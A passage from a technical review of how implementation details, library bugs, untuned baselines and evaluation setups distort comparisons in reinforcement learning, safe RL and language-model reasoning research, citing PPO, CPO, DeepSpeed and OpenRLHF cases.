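where A measures how much better the action turned out than expected. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rising once a good action has become 20 percent more likely. Researchers widely credited this clipping for PPO's higher scores.

The standard PPO implementation, in OpenAI Baselines, contains nine details that the PPO paper barely describes or leaves out. The TRPO baselines did not have them.

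| Detail | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | limits how far each update moves the prediction of future reward |
| Reward scaling | divides rewards by a running measure of their spread |
| Orthogonal initialisation | starts the networks from specially structured weights, scaled layer by layer |
| Learning-rate annealing | lowers the learning rate during training, on some tasks |
| Reward clipping | cuts off extreme rewards |
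| Observation normalisation | rescales sensor readings to mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Observation clipping | cuts off extreme readings |
| Tanh activations | uses a particular smooth function between network layers |
| Gradient clipping | caps the overall size of each update's gradient |

Reward scaling divides each new reward by the standard deviation, so far, of a running discounted sum of rewards, Rₜ = γRₜ₋₁ + rₜ, where γ is slightly below 1. If every reward in a task were multiplied by 100, the standard deviation would also grow by a factor of 100, and the scaled rewards would be nearly unchanged. One learning rate can therefore suit tasks with very different reward sizes. Without reward scaling, the same learning rate may produce updates that are far too large or too small, so copying a paper's hyperparameters into another codebase does not guarantee an equivalent run.

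Value clipping affects the network that predicts future reward. The obvious training loss is (V − target)², where V is the prediction. The PPO program uses the larger of that and

(clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − target)².

Suppose the old prediction was 10, the target is 12 and ε is 0.2. Once the new prediction V reaches 11, the plain loss is 1 and the clipped loss is (10.2 − 12)² = 3.24. The program takes the larger number, which no longer depends on V, so the loss stops moving the prediction toward the target until the next round. The effect of clipping depends on reward scaling, because a step of 0.2 is tiny if predictions run into the thousands but substantial if scaling has shrunk them to single digits.

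Engstrom and colleagues tested the first four of the nine details in all 16 on-off combinations, choosing the best learning rate for each combination. Testing all nine this way would have taken too much computing. Reward scaling, initialisation and annealing each had a clear effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest scores. In their main experiment, they removed the details from PPO and added them to TRPO, training at least 80 agents for each average.

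| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The usual comparison, between the first row and the last, gives PPO a lead of 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. PPO's lead is −56, 99 and 88 points if neither method has the details, and 242, 47 and −224 if both do. Averaging over the two orders, as in the invented braking example, attributes 93, 73 and −68 points to the algorithm and 408, 397 and 288 to the details. The details therefore account for more than 80 percent of PPO's lead in the usual comparison on Walker2d and Hopper, and for more than all of it on Humanoid.

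Engstrom and colleagues conclude that choosing between PPO and TRPO has little effect once the implementation details match. Their Humanoid results don't quite fit this conclusion, since TRPO outperforms PPO by a margin well outside the confidence intervals even when both include these details. Part of that margin may come from tuning. They searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but used the standard combination for PPO, and they also let TRPO's limit on step size change over time.

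They also removed the clipping of ρ from PPO and searched for implementation details that worked well with the rest of the algorithm. This version scored 2,867, 2,371 and 831, higher on all three tasks than PPO with clipping but without the details. On Humanoid, the distance between successive policies tended to grow during training without the details, but with them it peaked about halfway through and then shrank. Both algorithms are meant to control that distance, so it is hard to dismiss the details as mere engineering.

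Someone who wrote PPO from its paper alone could produce the weaker version and call it PPO in good faith. It is also easy to make mistakes. Engstrom et al. thank a colleague for finding a bug in their first implementation of both methods.

### Five versions of PPO on 56 games

Most researchers now take their baselines from a library. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked whether the choice of library matters. They used differential testing, which means giving the same inputs to programs that should behave alike and investigating any difference. Software engineers have long used this method to find bugs.

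They first looked for papers that treat implementations as interchangeable. They searched the papers accepted at two large AI conferences in 2023 for those with "reinforcement learning" in the title and references to at least two popular libraries. Sixteen of these either replaced an algorithm's original code with another version or switched between versions within one study. Adding seven papers from elsewhere brought the total to 23, published between 2017 and 2024. This shows that the practice exists at leading venues, but not how common it is.

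A pilot study compared five implementations of DQN, an older algorithm that learns the value of each possible action, on three Atari games. The training curves differed widely. One library filled gaps in the agent's visual memory with copies of a frame, and another filled them with zeros. The libraries also began reducing the agent's random exploration at different times.

For the main experiment, Hundal and colleagues chose PPO in five libraries: Baselines (the original), Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. They trained five agents per library on each of 56 Atari games, 1,400 runs in all, with settings close to those in the PPO paper. They scored each run as

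(agent's reward − random play) / (human player's reward − random play),

so a score above 1 is superhuman. Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL were superhuman in half of their runs. RLlib and Tianshou were superhuman in less than 15 percent.

Tianshou's developers traced their library's weak result to a misleading code example in its repository. RLlib's weak result is unexplained, and Hundal and colleagues concede that they may have misconfigured the library. The 15 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the libraries implement the algorithm itself differently. It is better evidence that a careful researcher can get a weak baseline by following a library's own examples. Such a baseline is as misleading as one caused by differences in the algorithm's code.

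The three strong libraries performed comparably overall but differed significantly on nine games. Hundal and colleagues searched the source code for causes, removed each difference they found and retrained the agents.

| Difference in the code | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|
| Longest allowed episode: over 108,000 frames in Baselines, exactly 108,000 in the other two | 3 of the 9 games no longer differed |
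| Function for clipping gradients | the same games still differed |
| Averaging of gradients across processes, in Baselines only | the same games still differed |

On the game Atlantis, Baselines scored about 2.09 million with its longer episodes and 0.85 million with the standard limit, against 0.88 and 0.95 million for the other two. Episode length is part of the environment E, so the one cause Hundal and colleagues confirmed was a different version of the test, which the library used by default. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL later pointed to two more differences, in value clipping and time-limit handling. These might explain the discrepancies in the remaining six games, but Hundal and colleagues don't report testing them.

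Some of the six remaining differences may be due to chance, since testing 56 games at a 5 percent threshold would produce about three false positives even if the libraries performed identically. With a Bonferroni correction for running 56 tests, four of the original nine games would still differ, and only Chopper Command would after the change to episode length. On that game, Stable Baselines3 scored 5,519 and CleanRL 6,057, while Baselines scored 914. The three libraries look close to interchangeable on average over Atari, but on at least one game the choice of library changes the score more than sixfold.

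Hundal and colleagues tested whether the choice of implementation can also change a study's conclusions. Using the DDPG program in Stable Baselines3 instead of the original one, they repeated part of another 2017 study, by Islam, Henderson and two colleagues. That study had recommended settings for DDPG, an algorithm for continuous controls such as motor forces, on HalfCheetah.

| Setting | Best value in the 2017 study | Result with the other program |
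|---|---|---|
| Network size | layers of 400 and 300 units | tied with layers of 100 and 100 |
| Reward scale | 1 (no scaling) | tied with both alternatives |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 again |

Hundal and colleagues describe two of the three outcomes as flipped, but both changed from clear wins to ties, not to losses. With five runs per group, a tie may only mean that there were too few runs to show a difference. Hundal and colleagues also compared their results with the published curves instead of rerunning the original program, so other differences may have contributed. Still, anyone who followed the 2017 advice with the newer program would have gained nothing from two of its three recommendations.

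### Constrained policy optimisation in three codebases

The oldest such puzzle in safe RL concerns constrained policy optimisation (CPO). At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that stay close to the current policy and have a predicted cost within the limit d. It recalculates the weight on cost at every update, whereas a Lagrangian method carries its multiplier λ over from one update to the next.

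Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that the cost after an ideal update is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

Here δ limits the size of the update, γ is the discount factor, and ε_C is the largest expected change in cost, across all states, from taking one action under the new policy instead of the old one. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400 ε_C. Even an ε_C of 0.1 would allow a cost 140 above the limit, so the guarantee is far too loose to keep CPO near a limit of 25.

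In practice, CPO's safety depends on numerical shortcuts. The program replaces the reward and the cost with linear approximations, estimates both from sampled episodes, and solves for each policy update iteratively to avoid inverting a huge matrix. It shrinks the update if the estimated cost is too high, and if no allowed update exists, it makes one meant only to reduce cost. Ji and colleagues, who built Safety-Gymnasium, note that such approximations occasionally produce bad updates. Two programmers could implement almost every part of this procedure differently.

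In the 2017 experiments, simulated robots ran in circles while staying inside a narrower safe zone, or gathered apples among bombs. CPO kept cost close to the limit on every task, while a Lagrangian baseline often overshot or undershot. In OpenAI's 2019 benchmark, Ray and colleagues found the reverse. CPO incurred 0.59 of the unconstrained agent's excess cost, compared with 0.018 for TRPO-Lagrangian, the Lagrangian method most similar to CPO. With the four-legged robot, CPO's excess cost was slightly higher than the unconstrained agent's.

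Ray and colleagues left out CPO's failure predictor, and this omission is an obvious possible cause of the large violation in 2019. The predictor added to the cost an estimate of the chance that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state, which gave CPO a margin of safety. But Achiam and colleagues also ran CPO without it and found that the true cost still came close to the limit. The omission can therefore explain such a large violation only if the predictor matters much more on harder tasks. CPO without the predictor also stayed within the limit on most tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym.

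The Lagrangian baseline that CPO was compared with also changed. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues gave it the same kind of policy update as CPO to keep the comparison fair. They used a constant step size for λ and started λ at 0 or, in one variant, at 1,000, and the baseline was sensitive to this starting value. Ray and colleagues tuned their Lagrangian methods by hand. A stronger Lagrangian method could explain why the ranking changed, but not why CPO began to break the limit.

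The 2017 paper and the 2019 benchmark even define cost differently. The paper constrains discounted cost, so later violations count for less. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe contact at step 500 counts for less than 1 percent of one at the start. The benchmark counts all 1,000 steps equally.

Ray and colleagues' explanation was that their tasks were harder, and later results support it. The *On-Policy Algorithms* page in the documentation for OmniSafe, a newer library of safe RL methods, gives CPO's results on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. The same implementation of CPO stayed within the limit on all six speed-limit tasks, with average costs between 0.2 and 21.9, but exceeded it on all eight navigation tasks, with average costs between 28.8 and 48.9.

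CPO also behaves differently in the two codebases on similar tasks, so task difficulty doesn't explain everything. The table reports both sets of results on Ray and colleagues' scale, where 1 is the reward or excess cost of ordinary PPO in the same codebase. The OmniSafe rows are rough conversions from its published averages.

| Navigation tasks | CPO: reward | CPO: excess cost | TRPO-Lagrangian: reward | TRPO-Lagrangian: excess cost |
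|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues, Point robot | 1.01 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Ray and colleagues, Car robot | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| OmniSafe, Point robot | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| OmniSafe, Car robot | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

In the 2019 results, CPO earned nearly as much reward as an agent with no constraint and was clearly unsafe. In OmniSafe, it earns about as little reward as TRPO-Lagrangian and exceeds the safety limit by much less than it did in 2019. A new safe method that earned half of PPO's reward would therefore look poor on reward compared with the 2019 CPO baseline, but excellent compared with OmniSafe's.

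The two sets of tasks differ, since the 2019 averages include box-pushing tasks that the OmniSafe results lack, and Safety-Gymnasium has adjusted both robots. TRPO-Lagrangian's relative reward on the Point robot also fell, from 0.57 to 0.34, so the tasks probably account for part of the change. But CPO's fell much further, from 1.01 to 0.31. The rest of its drop may come from the code, the settings or the new tasks being especially hard for CPO. Running both programs on one version of the tasks would narrow down the cause.

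### OmniSafe's check against other libraries

Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built the *OmniSafe* library partly because nobody was maintaining OpenAI's 2019 code, which relied on an outdated version of TensorFlow. To check their code, they compared their versions of seven standard algorithms with those in Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3 on the six speed-limit tasks. These are the average rewards for PPO.

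| Task | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 | 2,607 | 1,781 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 | 6,299 | 5,075 |
| Hopper | 2,680 | 1,835 | 839 |
| Humanoid | 1,106 | 677 | 763 |
| Swimmer | 113 | 38 | 274 |
| Walker2d | 3,806 | 3,748 | 3,304 |

Ji, Zhou and colleagues write that the comparison gave them confidence in their algorithms. It makes a crippling bug in OmniSafe's PPO unlikely, since that version had the highest average on four of the six tasks. But it is poor evidence that the three programs are equivalent. The highest score is 2.4 times the lowest on Ant and 7 times the lowest on Swimmer, and all three are close only on Walker2d. Results also varied a lot within each library, with standard deviations on HalfCheetah, for example, between about 1,600 and 2,200.

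Stable-Baselines3 used settings tailored to each task, while OmniSafe used one set for all of them, so the comparison varies both the hyperparameters h and the implementation i. Tailored settings should have helped Stable-Baselines3, yet its PPO had the lowest average on three tasks. The numbers may also contain a copying error, because two different Tianshou algorithms have exactly the same average on Walker2d, 3,372.59.

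Results from OmniSafe and Tianshou were much closer for SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that learns from stored past experience. Their averages were within about 11 percent of each other on all six tasks. How interchangeable two libraries are may therefore depend on the algorithm, and PPO, with its many undocumented details, could be one of the worse cases.

This check compared only rewards, on seven algorithms that all ignore cost. It did not cover the update of λ, the estimate of future cost or CPO's search for a safe step, the parts that distinguish a safe RL library from an ordinary one.

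### From Atari to safety tasks

The Atari results suggest that two implementations of a safe RL method may also perform differently. PPO-Lagrangian contains PPO, so it inherits the implementation details of each library's PPO. OmniSafe's comparison shows large gaps between libraries on robot tasks from a safety suite, although different settings may have caused some of them.

A constraint could make these details matter more. Suppose one program divides rewards by 50 and leaves costs alone. At the same penalty weight λ, each unit of cost then offsets 50 times as much of the original reward. The method can correct this by adjusting λ, but that takes time, and the agent may be far too cautious early in training. Two programs with the same starting λ would then differ in reward and in the amount of harm during training. Near the cost limit, even a small difference in cost could change whether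 the agent is judged safe.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. The only cause Hundal and colleagues confirmed was a limit on Atari episode length, which has no direct counterpart in a suite that fixes its own episode length. A binding constraint can also shrink differences in reward, as it does on the ant task in Safety-Gymnasium.

Running every method in one library would remove many of the differences between programs, but it does not guarantee a fair comparison. The same implementation details can help one method more than another. In Engstrom and colleagues' Humanoid experiment, the same family of details raised TRPO's reward by 444 and PPO's by 132. A shared library can also contain a bug that affects all the methods run in it, as with the language-model training frameworks in the next section.

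PPO-Lagrangian, a constrained method, allows one rough comparison. On the easiest constrained version of Point Goal, OmniSafe's implementation had a reward of 13.0 and a cost of 25.8, while Ji and colleagues reported 12.5 and 37.6 with Safety-Gymnasium. The rewards are close. The costs differ by about 12, but the spread around OmniSafe's cost is 35, so chance could easily explain the gap. The two teams also overlap heavily, so agreement between their programs is less informative than agreement between independent ones.

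None of these studies tests the same constrained method from several libraries on identical tasks with matched settings, so the inference from Atari to safety tasks is plausible but untested for cost, the measure that matters most. A proper test would compare both cost and reward, use enough runs to account for spreads like the one above, and include many tasks. Hundal and colleagues calculate that a popular five-game subset of Atari would have missed six of the nine games on which their strong libraries differed.

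## Can a faulty baseline create a gain that is not there?

A bug that weakens the older method but not the new one can make the new method appear better when it is not. This happened in research on training language models to reason, where several groups reported in 2025 and 2026 that a new family of methods beat the standard approach. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports two bugs in the software behind the baselines. With both fixed, the standard approach beat the new methods on mathematics.

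The standard approach has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked solutions, here a stronger model's solutions to maths problems. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and a program rewards those that reach the right answer. The model learns almost nothing from reinforcement learning on problems it never solves, and imitation alone does not make it practise its own reasoning. The new "mixed-policy" methods try to avoid both weaknesses by combining imitation and reinforcement learning in one stage. For example, LUFFY places an expert solution among the model's own attempts at a problem, and ReLIFT switches to imitation for problems the model has failed to solve.

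### Lost gradients

SFT reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) of a worked solution. For each parameter, the program calculates a gradient, which measures how the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. An optimiser then uses the gradients to update the parameters.

The SFT baselines used batches of 64 solutions per update. A batch that large often doesn't fit in a graphics processor's memory, so the program splits it into micro-batches, processes them in turn and adds up their gradients before updating the model. Researchers can save more memory by moving the optimiser to the computer's main processor. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, supports both techniques, but a bug appeared when researchers used them together.

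Suppose a batch consists of four micro-batches whose gradients for one parameter are 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.3.

1. The graphics processor calculates the first gradient, and DeepSpeed copies 0.2 to the main processor.
2. The graphics processor calculates the other three and adds them up correctly, reaching 0.8.
3. DeepSpeed never copies the new total, because the copying instruction runs only for the first micro-batch.
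4. The optimiser updates the parameter as if the gradient were 0.2.

Three quarters of the batch therefore does not affect the update. If −0.1 had come first, the parameter would have moved in the wrong direction. The optimiser in these runs rescales gradients by their recent size, so the missing examples probably did more harm than the smaller gradient total. The run does not crash, and the model still learns something from every update, so it looks like an ordinary, mediocre training run.

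DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, a patch from September 2024, introduced the bug while correcting an error in how the same code counted micro-batches. Limozin contributed the repair, *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, in April 2026. According to its description, a comment on the 2024 patch had already pointed out the problem. Soon afterwards, another DeepSpeed patch, *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*, repaired a related fault that discarded every gradient except the last when a program split its batches in a different way.

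### An average of averages

The other bug was in OpenRLHF, a framework for SFT and reinforcement learning. SFT is supposed to give every token in the worked solutions equal weight. OpenRLHF instead averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged the results. The two calculations give the same result only if all micro-batches contain the same number of tokens. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL*, the documentation for another training library, warns against this mistake.

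Suppose one micro-batch holds a solution of 900 tokens with an average loss of 0.5, and another holds a solution of 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.5. The correct average is

(900 × 0.5 + 100 × 1.5) / 1,000 = 0.6,

but the average of averages is

(0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.0.

In the faulty version, a token in the short solution has nine times the weight of a token in the long one, so training overemphasizes short solutions. The same error occurs when several processors each average over their own share of a batch. Limozin and colleagues trace it to code for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general text. That code packs text so that every processor gets the same number of tokens, which makes averaging this way harmless. In SFT the solutions differ in length, so the error affects almost every update.

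### Why the new methods escaped

LUFFY trained its SFT baseline in OpenRLHF, with DeepSpeed's optimiser running on the CPU, but built its own method in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed. The optimiser bug therefore lowered only the baseline's score. In the notation S(a, i, h, E, m), the two methods differed in the implementation i. If both had run on DeepSpeed in the same way, both would probably have lost points, and some of the error might have cancelled out.

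The averaging bug was less one-sided, because early versions of verl had it too. Limozin and colleagues also corrected it in their reimplementations of LUFFY and ReLIFT.

The evidence of a faulty baseline is less direct for some of the other mixed-policy methods. Prefix-RFT took its SFT baselines from the LUFFY paper and so inherited the error. ReLIFT used Llama-Factory, another framework that can run on DeepSpeed, but has not released its exact configuration. HPT does not describe its SFT settings in detail. SRFT's baseline was weak mainly because of unequal tuning rather than this error, as its learning rate was ten times lower than the others used.

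### Repairing the baseline

To measure the effect of the faults, Limozin and colleagues trained the SFT baseline with each combination of fixes, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly available maths model with seven billion parameters. They trained each version three times and tested it on five maths benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

| SFT program | Average score | Standard deviation |
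|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| Separate implementation in verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The broken optimiser caused nearly all of the 5.7-point loss. Fixing the averaging added 0.8 points when the optimiser was still broken and 0.6 when it worked. With only three runs per version, the 0.8 could easily be chance. The 0.6 is somewhat more convincing because those runs varied less. The repaired program agrees with the separate implementation to within 0.2 points, so another large bug in either is unlikely.

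The published scores of the mixed-policy methods on the same six benchmarks show what the bugs did to the comparison.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT with both bugs | 48.3 |
| ReLIFT, published | 52.6 |
| LUFFY, published | 52.7 |
| Prefix-RFT, published | 53.8 |
| HPT, published | 53.8 |
| SFT with both bugs fixed | 54.0 |
| SRFT, published | 55.9 |
| SFT followed by reinforcement learning, in verl | 58.9 |

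All five new methods beat the faulty baseline by at least 4 points, but only SRFT beats the repaired one, which includes just the first stage of the standard approach. After the repair, LUFFY goes from 4.4 points ahead of SFT to 1.3 points behind it.

For their main comparison, Limozin and colleagues replaced MMLU-Pro with a sixth maths benchmark. The standard approach, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, averaged 57.0, against 53.2 for SRFT, the best mixed-policy method. With the reinforcement learning cut from 500 steps to 50, the standard approach still scored 55.6 and used a little over half as much compute as LUFFY.

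The 3.8-point lead comes from comparing a new run with a number quoted from the SRFT paper, so it depends on how SRFT's developers ran their evaluation. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) reports that the link to SRFT's code had expired, that training with another group's version kept collapsing, and that SRFT's released 1.5B model scored far below the paper's own method. That model is smaller, so its score is only weak evidence about the published 7B score. If the 7B score is too high, the true lead is larger than 3.8 points.

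Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY and ReLIFT once each. LUFFY scored 46.3 on the maths benchmarks, below its published 50.1. The corrected pipeline also beats the published score, by 6.9 points, so a less careful rerun of LUFFY could not explain the pipeline's whole lead.

On Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, the standard approach averaged 43.7 and the best mixed-policy method 21.5, a lead of 22.2 points. This gap is less informative about the bugs because it mostly reflects the benefit of doing SFT first. Llama saw little mathematics in pretraining, so without an SFT stage it rarely solves a problem and earns little reward. After SFT, it started reinforcement learning with a reward on about 60 percent of its attempts, while the rate under LUFFY and ReLIFT never exceeded 30 percent. The experiment that separates the two bugs covers only the Qwen model, so it is unclear by how many points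 they would lower scores on Llama. Three of the five mixed-policy scores also come from papers that used a simpler prompt.

Limozin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the published comparisons. They tested two models of similar size and trained them only on mathematics. On three tests of science and general knowledge, the corrected pipeline scored 59.9, below SRFT's published average of 62.5. A mixed-policy stage might also improve a model that has already had proper SFT, but none of the criticised papers tested this. The mixed-policy teams do not appear to have published a reply.

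In a similar case from robotics, the bugs were in the benchmarks. *Faster and Better?* (2026) examined techniques for speeding up models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. On one set of tasks, fixing the benchmark raised the success rate of the ordinary, slower model from 0.4 to 53.2 percent and moved it from last place to first. On another task, the ordinary model gained 17 points and the accelerated versions gained 6 to 10. Although every method ran on the same faulty benchmark, the bugs lowered the ordinary model's scores the most.

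### The untrained model as a baseline

When researchers claim that reinforcement learning improved a model, their baseline is often the same model before training. That baseline needs no training code, but a poor evaluation can still understate its score. The prompt may confuse the model, the token limit may cut off its answer, or the answer parser may search the wrong part of the output.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared the papers' starting scores with official figures from the models' developers and results from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which re-evaluated many models under one setup. They concluded that most of the papers had substantially understated the starting model's score, so the size of the improvement was unclear. In several cases, the trained model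 scored below the properly evaluated starting model.

One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 21.4 points. Another, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found that training a smaller model on a single problem more than doubled its accuracy. The table compares their MATH-500 scores with the re-evaluated starting scores.

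| Training | Start, as published | Start, re-evaluated | After training, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards, 7B model | about 49 | 64.3 | about 70 |
| Rewards for answer format only, 7B model | about 49 | 64.3 | about 65 |
| Rewards for correct answers, 7B model | about 49 | 64.3 | about 78 |
| One training problem, 1.5B model | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 |

With the re-evaluated starting scores, the gain from random rewards falls from 21 points to about 6, and the gain from format rewards nearly disappears. The gain from training on one problem falls from 37.6 points to 21.9.

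Each of these smaller gains subtracts a score obtained under one evaluation setup from a score obtained under another, so it is not a corrected estimate. A setup that adds 15 points to the untrained model's score might also add points to the trained model's, in which case the original gain could be about right. Checking this would require testing both models under the same setup, which would be possible if researchers published their trained models and individual outputs, as Chandak and colleagues asked. Until then, the comparison shows that the published gains are poorly supported, but not that they are false.

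Some claims in these papers also don't depend on the starting score. Wang and colleagues found that training on one problem brought the model to 73.6, the same score as training on 1,209. They evaluated both trained models in the same way, so a low starting score cannot explain the tie. But it does affect how to interpret the tie, because if much of the training only teaches the model to present its answers properly, it is less surprising that one problem is enough. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that format correction may account for most of the improvement with some training problems, and for a similarly large part with the full dataset.

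*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, published in June 2025 by the *Spurious Rewards* team, is close to a reply to the critique, although it does not address it by name. It accepts that different prompts lead papers to report different baselines, but maintains that its results hold across several prompts. It also reports that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. This supports part of the critique, because changing the prompt raised the score nearly as much as training with random rewards did. But the placeholder text also beat the prompt from the standardised re-evaluation, which makes it harder to say which baseline is correct.

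The random-reward result may have explanations other than poor evaluation. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the training amplifies habits the model already has, whether the model had seen the test problems before, or whether it was strong to begin with. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The review considers the question open. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that many such surprising results appear only when a model is already strong on the task, while ordinary reinforcement learning also works on harder tasks.

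### Testing both models under one setup

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* avoids the problem of mixed setups by testing the starting and trained models in the same setup. It covers six maths benchmarks, with ten runs per model on the small ones and three on the others. These are its results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three models that other groups trained from it with reinforcement learning. AIME is an American mathematics contest, and these tests use 30 questions from each year.

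| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |

The gains of 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 are much larger than the variation between runs, so reinforcement learning did improve these models' scores there. Almost none of the improvement carried over to the newer AIME questions, which the study attributes to overfitting. Methods that started from a small model already trained to reason did worse. Most produced no meaningful improvement, and only DeepScaleR improved scores robustly across the benchmarks.

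Random variation could explain some of the earlier claims. A single AIME question is worth 3.3 points. The small reasoning model averaged 28.7 on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 between runs, and a trained version called Open-RS1 averaged 28.9, with a standard deviation of 6.0. If each model were run once, the trained one would score at least 10 points higher about one time in ten, even though the averages are nearly equal. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several benchmarks, but none was statistically significant in the re-evaluation.

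Giving two models the same prompt can still put one at a disadvantage. Models trained to follow instructions were most accurate with a maths-specific prompt in their own chat format, while models without that training, such as Qwen2.5-Math, may do better with no special format. Short token limits also lowered scores, especially for models that write long solutions.

Accuracy also differed noticeably when the same model ran on a different computing cluster, even after averaging over several seeds. The study then compared two evaluation programs, keeping the model, hardware, seeds and sampling settings the same. One model scored 26.6 on AIME 2024 in both programs, while another scored 22.2 in one and 17.7 in the other, a larger gap than the 1 to 2 points the study describes as general. With three runs per model on 30 questions, chance may account for some of that gap.

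### One set of outputs, two ways of reading it

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) isolated one cause of understated baselines by keeping the models' outputs fixed and changing only the program that reads the answers. Many such programs look for the final answer inside a box command. Before reinforcement learning, a model may instead write "The correct answer is B", which is correct but which the program misses. After training, the model puts the same answer in a box and gets credit for it.

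Lyu tested four pairs of 7B models, each an untrained model and one trained from it, on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. In the comparisons where answer parsers from public code showed a clear gain from training, the gain averaged 22.5 points. A parser that accepted answers in either format found a gain of only 4.0 points in the same outputs, so 82 percent of the apparent gain came from a change in answer format. The figure was 77 percent when language models read the answers without seeing the key or the original scores. Including every comparison with a nonzero apparent gain lowers the 82 percent figure to 75 percent.

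This avoids the main weakness of the seven-paper comparison, because it uses the same test and the same reader for both models. But Lyu wrote the prompts and applied some of the readers to benchmarks that the readers' developers had not used them for, so the 82 percent figure does not describe published scores. With a pair of larger, 32-billion-parameter models, almost none of the gain came from format. On MATH-500 and another maths benchmark, the untrained models already boxed nearly all of the answers that Lyu's program could read, so format alone is unlikely to explain the MATH-500 gains in the re-evaluation above.

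### Alignment training on the same software

Researchers also use SFT followed by reinforcement learning to train models to refuse dangerous requests or follow human preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which gives OpenRLHF its name, is a standard technique for this. Limozin and colleagues warn that the bugs could undermine findings in other fields that use the affected frameworks, but they do not identify a safety-training result that depends on either bug. The distortion is therefore possible in alignment research but has not been demonstrated.

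The optimiser bug could make safety results look better than they are, whether it affects the baseline or an attack. Suppose a group compares a new safety-training method in verl with an SFT baseline that has the bug. The baseline learns less from its examples of safe behaviour, so the new method looks better than it is. Suppose another group tests whether an attacker can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. If the attack runs on the faulty optimiser, it will probably be weaker than it should be, and the safeguards will look more durable than they are.

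The averaging bug could especially affect refusals because they tend to be short. If one micro-batch contains a 20-token refusal and another a 400-token helpful answer, each token of the refusal gets 20 times as much weight as each token of the answer. A model trained this way might refuse more often, and a researcher could mistake that for an effect of the safety method. The bug did little harm in mathematics, where the training solutions were all fairly long, but a mixture of refusals and full answers could vary much more in length.

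Such errors are difficult to notice from the results alone. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, which covers this kind of training, describes the hardest bugs as "silent implementation mistakes". For the optimiser bug, at least, a good record of the training run would show whether the run was affected. The bug affects runs that used a DeepSpeed version from between the 2024 patch and the 2026 repair, kept the optimiser on the main processor and split each batch into several micro-batches. Groups that recorded these settings can check an old result in minutes, but others may have to retrain their baselines.

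## How much of a gain survives when the older method is tuned as carefully as the new one?

A baseline can be weak even if its code is correct. In the mathematics comparisons above, SRFT's fine-tuning baseline was weak mainly because its learning rate was a tenth of that in the other papers. Researchers often try many settings while developing their own method, then run the older one with whatever settings its paper or library suggests. The comparison then favours the method that was tuned more, even if every run is honest.

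### The best of twenty tries

Suppose a method's scores across different settings follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The chance that n independent tries all score below μ + xs is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected best score is therefore μ + s·e(n), with

e(n) = ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

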